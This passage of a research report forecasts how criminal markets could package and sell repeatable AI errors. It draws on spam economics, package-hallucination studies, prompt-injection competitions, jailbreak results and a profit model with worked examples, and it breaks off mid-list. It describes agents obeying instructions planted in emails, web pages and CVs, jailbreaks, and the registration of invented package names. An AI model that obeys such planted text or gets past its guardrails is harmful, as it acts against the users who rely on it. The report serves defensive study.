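# How criminal markets may industrialize the exploitation of systematic AI errors

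## Background on criminal services and AI errors

Crime as a service is the sale or rental of one part of a crime to other criminals. Someone who wants to run an online fraud can buy fake accounts from one seller, rent computers from another and pay somebody else to move the money, much as a small shop buys web hosting and card processing. Researchers have tracked this trade since at least the mid-2000s, mainly in spam, stolen cards and malicious software. Errors in AI systems could become another product in it. Some of these errors recur whenever the same conditions do, so a criminal who finds one can use it many times, package it and sell it. How far this goes will depend on how AI systems fail and how criminal markets turn discoveries into products.

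### From lone operators to suppliers

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the computer criminals of the 1980s as a tiny population of fairly skilled enthusiasts who met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and used them to break into corporate and government networks. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, with novices who ran other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. The tools were awkward and buyers needed help to set them up, so a side business in customer assistance developed. In time the toolmakers found that they earned more by selling the tool and the skilled labour together as a service. This shift is part of a wider process called commoditization, in which a criminal skill becomes a standard product that strangers can buy.

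Spam changed from a business that one person ran into one that several groups share. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a survey of research on the underground economy, lists what an early spammer had to manage alone: sending the email, collecting addresses, building a shop site, finding hosting, registering domains, buying and storing the goods, taking payments and answering customers. Blacklists of sending addresses, and laws such as the CAN-SPAM Act in the United States, helped to break up this business, and affiliate programmes replaced it. In an affiliate programme, one group runs the shop, the payments and the deliveries, while independent advertisers, called affiliates, bring in customers for a commission of 30 to 50 per cent of each sale. Affiliates hold no stock and can leave for another programme at any time. Because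 the programme pays only for sales, trying out a new idea costs almost nothing, and the programme can take on hundreds or thousands of affiliates and lose little if most of them are useless.

Advertisements are weak evidence of how many criminals actually buy their parts this way. Thomas and colleagues called this an open question in 2015 and warned that researchers can't see careful offenders who avoid public forums. Hughes and colleagues write that most online crime now relies on ready-made resources that circulate online. This supports the general picture, but some of those resources may be free scripts copied from forums rather than paid services.

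### The handbag seller's suppliers

Thomas and colleagues describe one supply chain in detail. A spammer who wants to sell replica designer handbags to people on Twitter needs a large number of fake accounts, which an account merchant supplies. Because Twitter tries to stop bulk registration, the merchant needs suppliers too. Proxy services relay traffic through other computers to hide that all the registrations come from one place. Human workers solve CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Another business keeps stocks of foreign SIM cards and answers the text messages that check for a real phone.

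The spammer uses the accounts to post links. When a customer clicks on one, one supplier provides the web address, another provides the server behind it, and an affiliate programme takes the order. The programme charges the customer's card and arranges delivery of a fake handbag from an illegal manufacturer. The spammer receives a commission.

Thomas and colleagues also collected advertised prices for many of these parts.

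| Part of the chain | What the buyer gets | Advertised price, about 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Twitter accounts | $1–20 per 1,000 |
| Proxies | 150 internet addresses | $25 a month |
| CAPTCHA solving | Solved puzzles | $1–2 per 1,000 |
| Phone checks | SIM cards | $140–420 per 1,000 |
| Hosting | Infected computers in the US or UK | $100–180 per 1,000 |

These are asking prices, and some sellers ask far more (up to $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs) or are themselves frauds. Still, at a typical price of $200 and a commission of 30 per cent, one handbag earns the spammer $60, enough to buy 3,000 Twitter accounts at the top of the price range. The spammer never has to learn how to defeat a CAPTCHA, because each technical defence along the chain has become a cost to the buyer. Phone checks, for example, raised the price of Google accounts from roughly $30 to $500 per 1,000, until sellers found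 easier ways to get foreign SIM cards.

Thomas and colleagues use chains like this one to draw their main distinction, between profit centres and support centres. A profit centre brings victims' money into the criminal economy, as the handbag sale does here. A support centre earns its money from other criminals, as the account merchant and the CAPTCHA solvers do. Support centres can therefore survive only while a profit centre further down the chain keeps bringing in money. This makes a forum full of advertisements for a new service weak evidence of harm until someone can identify the victims whose money would sustain the service.

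Thomas and colleagues also define support centres as having no credible non-criminal use. That condition is hard to maintain, because their own survey includes freelance writers who produce spam articles for $2 to $4 each, a market they concede is not explicitly malicious. The condition would fit AI even worse, since so many of the useful tools are ordinary commercial products, and the sounder test is who pays for the service.

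Profit centres range from selling dubious goods to theft. Sellers of fake anti-virus software warned people of infections that did not exist, and 2.2 per cent of those who saw the warnings paid. The sellers took about $130 million between 2008 and 2010, according to their own records. Most such estimates are less reliable. Of the eleven that Thomas and colleagues gathered, seven came from law enforcement or industry and were made by unknown methods. Thieves also need a cash-out, a way to turn what they steal into money they can spend, and researchers know least about that part.

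The exploit kit is a close precedent for a trade in AI errors. It is a ready-made package that infects visitors to a website through flaws in their browsers. One kit, Blackhole, cost about $1,500 a year, or $50 a day with a server included. Its customers rented the means to exploit flaws they had not found and did not understand.

### Language models, agents and their failures

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as translating or summarising. The user submits text, called a prompt, and the model answers by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most products choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

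An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, as well as answering questions. This matters to a thief because a chatbot's mistake usually costs someone money only if a person acts on it, while an agent with access to a payment card can complete a purchase on its own.

Developers use training, filters and account checks, known as guardrails, to try to prevent misuse of their models. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these guardrails, so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. Guardrails are weakest on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot close a user's account or withdraw a copy someone has already downloaded.

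Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI system reads, which the system wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. Unlike the user in a jailbreak, who is the attacker, the recruiter is the victim.

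A similar problem, SQL injection, affected websites for years. Attackers typed database commands into website forms, and the databases ran them. Developers fixed this by writing queries that keep visitors' input separate from commands. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because they process instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens and predict the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritize their instructions or by marking outside text as data. On this argument, neither measure removes the weakness, so it is safer to limit what a system can do once an attack succeeds.

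An invented fact, or hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two causes. The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The second cause is the way developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

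### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

A systematic error is one that an AI system repeats under recognisable conditions, so that someone can predict it and use it again. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is one, but in ten separate trials the model answered two or three. They also asked the model three times for one author's birthday, and it gave three different wrong dates. That error is random, because an observer could predict that the model would fail but not which date it would give.

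The letter count also shows that some errors are more repeatable than others. In those trials, people could have relied on the model to be wrong, but not to say "three".

Statisticians have a formal version of the distinction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same tasks to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An AI model's errors can come from bias, a tendency towards one particular wrong result, or variance, which is inconsistency between attempts. The share of error due to variance ranges from 0, where every failure is the same, to 1, where no failure is consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though this second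 trend was less clear.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute part of this. They asked leading models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each, and the models took the same position every time on 71 to 94 per cent of them. They also report that most conventional measures of consistency, applied to the raw data of Hägele and colleagues, show the opposite trend with model size. The two studies do disagree, but they also examined different kinds of task. Graham and colleagues used questions with little room for doubt and measured consistency regardless of whether the answers were right, while Hägele and colleagues found the most variation in long, difficult tasks. Criminals would be interested in the errors most likely to repeat, and both results are compatible with the guess that these occur in short, routine tasks.

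Models from different companies also share some errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Forecasting is very different from fraud, and some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. But if models also share the errors that matter for fraud, a seller could sell one discovered error to people attacking several products.

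### Tool, product and target

AI can be a tool, a product or a target for criminals. It is a tool when, for example, a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages or fix code. It is a product when it is sold. Hughes and colleagues describe an active resale trade in chatbot accounts, and *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes cracked versions of legitimate models sold as "dark AI". It is a target when a criminal profits from an error in a system that somebody else relies on, as with the doctored CV and the early business chatbots that users prompted to give away data or free services.

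In criminology, *Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021) similarly separates crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. As *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) summarises the scheme, crimes with AI use it as an instrument, crimes against AI exploit its weaknesses, and in crimes by AI the system acts as an intermediary, as when an agent bought illegal goods online. The scheme sorts offences by the part AI plays in them, not by who sells what to whom, so it has no separate category for resale, which is a serious gap for a study of markets.

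This report is about AI as a target of crime. AI as a tool or a product is relevant where it helps criminals attack AI systems, for instance when a criminal uses one model to search for errors in another or tests an attack from a resold account. Jailbreaks are a borderline case. A jailbroken chatbot is sold as a product, but it relies on a systematic error in the original developer's guardrails and loses its value when the developer fixes them.

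### The forecasting task

These crimes are hard to count. Maras points out that there are no standard worldwide definitions or reporting systems for AI crime, and Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion in underground forums of exploiting other people's AI systems before 2026. Defenders can forecast instead of waiting for good statistics, which may arrive only after the trade has matured.

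Forecasting how criminals will exploit AI errors starts with identifying which errors repeat reliably enough that a stranger would pay for them. Exploitation must also be profitable, because criminals won't adopt it widely if it costs more than it earns. Where it is profitable, the work divides into jobs, some of which will suit outside suppliers, as CAPTCHA solving did. The forecast also depends on how quickly knowledge of an error spreads compared with how quickly the developer repairs it. Finally, a shortage of victims, vulnerable systems or ways to cash out can limit the trade's size long before a shortage of willing criminals does.

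Thomas and colleagues review past attempts to stop such crimes and argue that a criminal who buys in every part of a crime is vulnerable to disruption. The handbag seller can replace a blocked Twitter account for two cents at most, but may find it harder to replace whoever processes the card payments, which may make payments a better place to intervene.

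## Deciding which AI errors criminals can rely on

A recurring AI error can support a business only if it also works on victims the seller has never met and keeps working until the fraudster who buys it has earned back the price. Researchers can use five tests to measure whether an error meets these conditions.

| Test | What the criminal needs | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same input, or an ordinary variation of it, brings the same failure | Run the input many times and count how often the failure returns |
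| Transfer | The failure also affects other users and other models | Try what worked on one model on others, or count how often models give the same wrong answer |
| Advance checking | The criminal can find out beforehand whether the error will work | Count the trials, money and exposure it takes to predict success on the real target |
| Survival | The error lasts long enough to repay the cost of finding it | Re-run a fixed set of failures on each new version and record when each one stops working |
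| Money | The error leads to a victim's money or to something another criminal will buy | Trace every step from the failure to a payment |

An error that clearly fails any of these tests will probably not support a criminal business. Middling results are harder to interpret, because a cheap attack can fail most of the time and still make money.

### Invented software packages

Most software relies partly on packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes write code that requires a package that does not exist. If a criminal has published harmful code under that name, a programmer who follows the model's suggestion will install it.

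Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names in a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7 per cent did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open models.

To test repetition, researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43 per cent of cases and never came back in 39 per cent. An average recurrence rate would hide this split. If every name had a 50 per cent chance of returning on each run, only about one in a thousand would have returned all ten times. Some invented names are therefore nearly certain to recur while others are accidents, and anyone can tell which are which by running the prompt again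 several times.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they named, about the same rate as the commercial models in the older study. An earlier version of Churilov's paper gave higher figures, mainly because it counted some real packages as invented. Checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, so anyone who forecasts from such a study should first check how it identified wrong answers.

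Churilov took only one answer per prompt, so the ten-run figures still come from the older models. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence of repetition for a related mistake. It found that models named the wrong owner for 92 per cent of recently popular code repositories, and that the wrong names recurred across models and prompts.

Smaller models do much worse than the leading ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight open models in four programming languages and found that all of them invented packages. The smallest DeepSeek model invented 39 per cent of the packages it named, and the rates for larger models in the same family were 16 to 21 percentage points lower. People still run small models because they are cheap and private, so a forecast that covers only the best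 models will miss some likely victims.

### Mistakes that models share

An error is worth more to a seller if several models make it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

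Models from the same developer shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that models' errors won't become more varied as the models improve.

Multiple-choice questions probably make shared errors look more common than they are in many frauds, because they leave a model only a few ways to be wrong, while a package name can be almost anything. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the invented package names were each produced by only one model. In Churilov's re-test, all five models invented 104 of the 2,282 names, less than 5 per cent, but those 104 made up 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42 per cent. A criminal would care far more about these few names than about the many that only one model invents.

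A shared mistake is useful to a criminal only if the criminal can take control of whatever it points to, and some of the shared names cannot be registered. Churilov sent an earlier list of 127 shared names to PyPI and to Socket, a security company, and their replies suggested that an outsider could register only 53. The registries' own rules ruled out most of the others.

### One attack against many agents

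Prompt injection is different because the attacker writes the text that causes the error. An attack transfers when text that fooled one agent also fools another. The largest tests come from public competitions that award prizes for attacking agents doing simulated work.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to attack AI agents in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The same attacks tended to work on models from the same developer. Developers have since replaced those models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

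*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 13 models and 464 participants. The participants planted instructions in emails, web pages and code that an agent would read while working for a user. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

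Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks again on every model. Many failed the second time even on the model they had first fooled, although at least half of those that had fooled Claude and GPT models worked on them again. How often an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had first fooled. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others.

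One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is close to what a criminal market would need, since one skilled person could supply a template to many buyers, who would only have to change a few words.

These rates are probably higher than real criminals would achieve. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a thief would usually have neither advantage. Participants could also take an attack that had worked on one model and try it on the next, which may have made transfer look more common than it is.

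*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers newer models, including several from late 2026. Its attacks succeeded in 2.4 per cent of cases on Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 per cent on GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 per cent on Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 per cent on Grok 4.5. PromptArmor modelled its attacks on ones it had found in practice, so the results are not comparable with the competition's. But success rates varied very widely between models in both, so a buyer would want to know which model the victim's agent runs on before paying for an attack.

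### Checking an error before relying on it

Invented package names are cheap to check. Churilov estimates that a sweep on the scale of the re-test would cost about $1,160 in model fees, or roughly 50 cents for each distinct invented name. The questions are ordinary programming requests, so an AI developer would struggle to tell who is asking them for a bad reason.

Prompt injection is harder to check in private. A criminal can practise on an open-weight model without a developer watching, but the practice may be of little use against the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, and tried them on two Claude models. None worked on Opus 4.5, and 1 per cent worked on Sonnet 4.5. Practising on the real product is a better test, but the developer may notice. Even then, the victim's agent may have different tools and instructions from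 the one the criminal practised on.

Criminals have the most difficulty testing an AI error when a company uses the AI to make decisions about its own customers. To find out whether an insurer's system approves a certain kind of false claim, they have to submit one, and each attempt leaves a record tied to a name and an account.

### Do models change too quickly?

Developers release new models every few months, and a new model may not make the old one's mistakes. An error could therefore disappear before anyone has time to package and sell it, which is a serious objection to the idea of a trade in AI errors.

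Some newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks succeeded 33.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6 per cent on its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Grok fell from 91.4 to 33.3 per cent between versions 4.5 and 4.7. Developers are also looking for weaknesses more systematically. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to find flaws in the company's models so that OpenAI can fix them before wide release. But attacks succeeded more often on Kimi K3.1 Pro (50.0 per cent) than on the older Kimi K3 (31.4 per cent).

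The objection is much stronger for a single attack than for the weakness behind it. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how a developer can block particular attacks and leave the weakness in place. Researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained one copy of the model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from the other. When they tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the copy trained on more attacks did worse, losing control of up to 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. It was a small test of a small model, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

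The rate at which leading models invent package names has hardly changed since 2024, but the names themselves could have changed completely. A criminal who registered a hundred names in 2024 might own none that a current model suggests. Churilov found that the newer models suggest at least 23 names that once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries have since removed. This shows that some names last, but it is weaker evidence that invented names last, because the models may have learned these names while the packages still existed.

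The objection is weaker still because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Churilov suggests that some invented names come from tutorials and posts that call a real package by an informal name, which several companies' models then learn. Retraining one company's model doesn't correct the others, and that company's next model will probably learn from similar text. If Kim and colleagues are right that more accurate models share more errors, some mistakes may become more widespread as models improve.

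An error in a shared model is more valuable to criminals while it lasts, but also easier to lose. Many products run on the same few models, so one error can affect customers of unrelated companies, and a company that changes its chatbot supplier may end up with the same model as before. However, one repair to that model can protect all those products at once. Errors that come from shared data are likely to last longer, because no single developer can remove them everywhere.

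Old models also stay in use. A business that has downloaded an open-weight model may keep running it for years with the same errors.

A well-chosen check outside the model may threaten criminals more than a new model does. *PackMonitor* (2026), for example, proposes a system that blocks invented package names while the model is writing, whichever version is in use. An agent can also look up a name before installing the package. But Churilov points out that these checks can miss a name once a criminal has registered it, because the registry then lists it as a real package. The checks therefore work best on names that nobody has registered yet.

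Ordinary software bugs are easier to fix for good than a model's tendency to obey planted text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a bug in the Claude extension for Chrome, which did not check whether a click really came from the user. Programmers can correct that in one place. David C expects the tendency to obey planted text to last because there is no single faulty line to correct.

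### From an error to a payment

Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds, which is weak evidence of whether anyone can earn a living from it. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, one successful attack made an agent mark an urgent email as read. That could lose the victim a contract without earning the attacker any money. Criminals can profit from a harmful action only if it moves money or yields something they can sell, such as a password or access to a computer.

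Churilov's results suggest that criminals are not rushing to exploit every error they could. Only about 1 per cent of the invented package names had been registered six months later, and at least one of those packages carried malicious code. Researchers and defenders register names too, so the criminal share is probably lower. A list of the shared names had been public by mistake for most of that time, yet the names on it were no more likely to be registered. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large increase.

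Some people who find AI errors can also sell them legally. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for the version that opened in October. A criminal buyer has to offer a skilled finder enough to beat the legal alternative after the finder accounts for the risk of arrest.

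### Six kinds of error compared

The table applies the tests to six kinds of error and, for comparison, to wrong birthdays. "Yes", "partly" and "no" are based on evidence about that kind of error. "Likely" and "unlikely" are judgements based on how such systems work, and "unclear" means there is too little evidence for even a judgement.

| Error | Repeats | Transfers | Can be checked | Survives | Leads to money |
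|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package names | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Wrong web addresses or phone numbers | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Partly | Yes | Partly | Likely | Likely |
| Failed refusals | Likely | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Fooled identity checks | Unclear | Likely | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Lenient refund or claims decisions | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
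| Wrong birthdays | No | No | No | No | No |

Invented package names are the best-measured error, but their link to money is rather weak because a criminal who gets harmful code onto a programmer's computer still has to find something there to steal or sell. Prompt injection is more promising for criminals because an agent may already be able to make payments or read private files, although most attempts now fail against the most resistant models.

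Models sometimes invent web addresses that criminals could take over. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the brands did not control 34 per cent of the 131 addresses the model gave. Nearly 30 per cent of the addresses were unregistered or inactive, which left them open to a takeover. SC Media identifies the model as GPT-4.1, which is now old, and Techlicious adds that Netcraft did not say whether it had used a live chatbot that could check its links. Models make similar mistakes in code. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes invented web domains and GitHub accounts that a stranger could register.

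At other times the address is real and the model fails to see that it belongs to a fraudster. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about shopping for some 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. A criminal can build a site and see whether chatbots recommend it, without waiting for a model to invent an address. The same approach works with phone numbers. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) describes chatbots that send people to fake call centres, and *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports travellers who lost thousands of dollars. Errors that lead victims to ring the thief easily pass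 the money test. Whether they repeat is less certain, since none of these sources reports how often a chatbot gives the same bad address when asked again.

Jailbreaks exploit failed refusals, and criminals can make money by selling them to other criminals. The seller can immediately check that a jailbreak works by reading the model's answer. In the 2025 competition, direct attempts to make agents produce forbidden content succeeded in 4.8 per cent of sessions. When the organisers re-ran a selection of the best attacks, most agents broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. A jailbreak for a hosted chatbot may work for days or months, depending on when the developer fixes the flaw, whereas one for a downloaded model will work for as long as someone keeps a copy of that model.

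Criminals may exploit errors in identity checks, which compare a customer's face with a document or otherwise decide whether the customer is real. Thomas and colleagues found established markets for accounts that had passed weaker checks, so criminals could probably sell a reliable way to fool stronger ones. Companies that use the same supplier's system are likely to share its errors. Finding these errors is the main difficulty for criminals, because a company may limit attempts and usually keeps evidence of failed ones.

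Criminals could profit directly from lenient decisions on refunds or insurance claims. These decisions are short and routine, and model errors seem most likely to repeat in decisions of that kind. Hiring provides some indirect evidence on whether different models share errors. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the models' preferences had been unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews, but in the simulation about 20 per cent received none. Part of this agreement is reasonable, since some applicants are weak. But if models also tend to trust the same kinds of false claim, a story that deceives one insurer's model may deceive another's.

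Criminals couldn't rely on the wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected, because the answers varied too much for a criminal to prepare for one or promise it to a buyer. They also couldn't rely on the invented package names that never recurred in ten runs. An individual error can therefore be useless to criminals even if its kind scores well.

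## Calculating whether exploiting an error pays

A criminal can repeat an AI error reliably and still lose money on it. This formula sets what the error brings in against what it costs to exploit:

profit = R × T × (p × v × k − c) − F

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Attempts per day | 10,000 |
| T | Days until somebody fixes the error | Varies |
| p | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) |
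| v | Value taken in each success | $200 |
| k | Share the criminal keeps after cash-out | 0.5 |
| c | Cost of each attempt | $0.01 |
| F | Cost of finding and packaging the error | $20,000 |

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter formula, which multiplies the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracts the cost of finding and developing the attack. The longer formula has separate terms for the time until a fix and the cost of each attempt, because AI errors may not last long and most attempts to exploit them may fail.

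Several of these inputs come from the tests in the previous section. Repetition and transfer help determine p, survival determines T, and the steps from the error to a payment determine v and k.

### A worked example

The values in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. At 10,000 attempts a day, the criminal succeeds five times and takes a total of $1,000 from victims. The criminal loses half of that in cash-out and spends $100 on the attempts, which leaves $400 a day. At that rate, it takes 50 days to recover the $20,000. If the developer fixes the error after 30 days, the criminal has lost $8,000.

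The part in brackets is the margin, or average profit on one attempt. Here an attempt brings in five cents and costs one, so the margin is four cents. If only 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the margin would be zero and the criminal would never recover the $20,000, however long the error lasted. This margin is worth estimating first, because the other terms don't matter if it is negative.

An error in estimating p causes a proportionally larger error in estimated profit. If a tenth of the attacker's attempts failed because a language model made something up, daily profit in this example would fall by an eighth, because failed attempts still cost money. Carlini and colleagues argue that the attack would lose only a tenth of its value. Halving p would cut daily profit from $400 to $150.

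Spending belongs to F if the criminal can reuse what the money buys, and to c otherwise. *SecPO* (2026) reports that extra training to resist prompt injection raised the mean cost of a successful attack on one open model from $5.92 to $34.90. If the attack works on many victims, $34.90 is a trivial addition to F. If the criminal has to search again for every victim, that cost takes more than a third of the $100 that each success brings in. The real cost would be higher, since these averages leave out failed searches.

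The formula also leaves out the risk of arrest. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, model thieves who exploit a flaw in widely installed software and subtract the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty. In the example, a 1 per cent chance each day of a penalty that the criminal values at $40,000 would cancel the $400. Leaving this risk out is reasonable when the offender is anonymous and in another country, but less so when the offender has to file false insurance claims under a traceable name.

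### Twenty buyers for one discovery

Suppose that twenty criminals share the discovery and each makes 10,000 attempts a day on different victims. Together they earn $8,000 a day and recover the $20,000 after two and a half days. If the fix comes after 30 days, their combined profit is $220,000, whereas the lone criminal lost money.

This favours a market, because finding the error costs the same however many people use it. The finder could charge each of the twenty buyers $3,000 and make a $40,000 profit without robbing anyone. Each buyer would still break even after seven and a half days, but would take on the risk of an early fix.

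Sharing an error makes less sense when it is cheap to find. Churilov put the cost of a large sweep of invented package names at about $1,160. A lone criminal earning $400 a day would recover that in three days and have little reason to share the error. Buyers would also have little reason to pay much, since they could run the sweep themselves.

Sharing fails if the buyers compete for the same victims. Suppose the error yields five victims a day no matter how many criminals attack. Twenty buyers would together spend $2,000 a day on attempts and receive $500 after cash-out. Five buyers would only cover their daily costs, and two would need 67 days instead of 50 to recover the $20,000.

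Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain why reliable attacks are especially likely to leave criminals competing for the same victims. A criminal who tries the ten most common passwords gets into every account that uses one of them, but so does everyone else who tries the same list. When an attack succeeds only by luck, different criminals tend to get different victims. Systematic errors are predictable, which makes them worth buying but also leads their buyers to the same victims.

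More buyers may also lead the developer to fix the error sooner. In Schechter and Smith's model, each use of a flaw has some chance of revealing it to defenders, and doubling that chance halves what the flaw is worth to a thief. The worked example needs 500,000 attempts to break even, however many criminals share them. If the developer replaces the model on a fixed date, twenty buyers can make far more attempts before then than one can, so sharing pays. But if the developer notices the error after a million attempts, the total profit is $20,000 whether one criminal takes 100 days or twenty take five. A forecast of a market should therefore consider what would prompt the fix.

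### What spam earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured several of these terms for a real criminal business in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Storm's owners sent orders to the spam-sending computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the links in the orders that passed through them, so that the emails led to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a basket but got an error page at the checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

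Over 26 days, the infected computers received orders to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. These led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5 per cent of the botnet, which would put sales from the whole pharmacy campaign at around $7,000 a day.

In the formula, p was about 1 in 12 million and v was about $98. Pharmacy affiliate programmes paid commissions of 40 to 50 per cent, so k was at most about a half. The spammer would have kept about $3.93 for every million emails. Hiring someone to send a million emails cost a little under $80, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about $76 per million. To break even, the spammer would have needed a price about twenty times lower.

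Storm went on sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's owners were also the pharmacy's advertisers and so never paid the retail price for sending spam. Their evidence is that the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of mail providers as the emails that spread Storm itself, which only the owners had reason to send. If the researchers are right, the business survived because it did not buy from a support centre. A forecast shouldn't assume that criminals will always divide up the work, since a supplier's price can use up the whole profit margin.

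Another Storm campaign shows why a high success rate can be misleading. It tried to infect more computers with a program disguised as an electronic postcard, and succeeded about 47 times as often as the pharmacy emails. But even at $180 per thousand infected computers, the highest price Thomas and colleagues found, a million postcard emails produced only 68 cents' worth of infections, compared with the $3.93 from pharmacy spam.

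Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. Chance could easily have moved the number of sales by a third in either direction, but it is very unlikely to have changed it twentyfold, so the loss at retail prices is more certain than the estimate of $7,000 a day.

### Why many possible attacks never pay

Florêncio and Herley start from a puzzle. In one survey, 90 per cent of people shared passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts are hijacked each year below 5 per cent. If criminals exploited every weakness, the harm would be far greater. Their explanation has four premises:

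1. Internet users vastly outnumber criminals, so most criminals have to attack in bulk.
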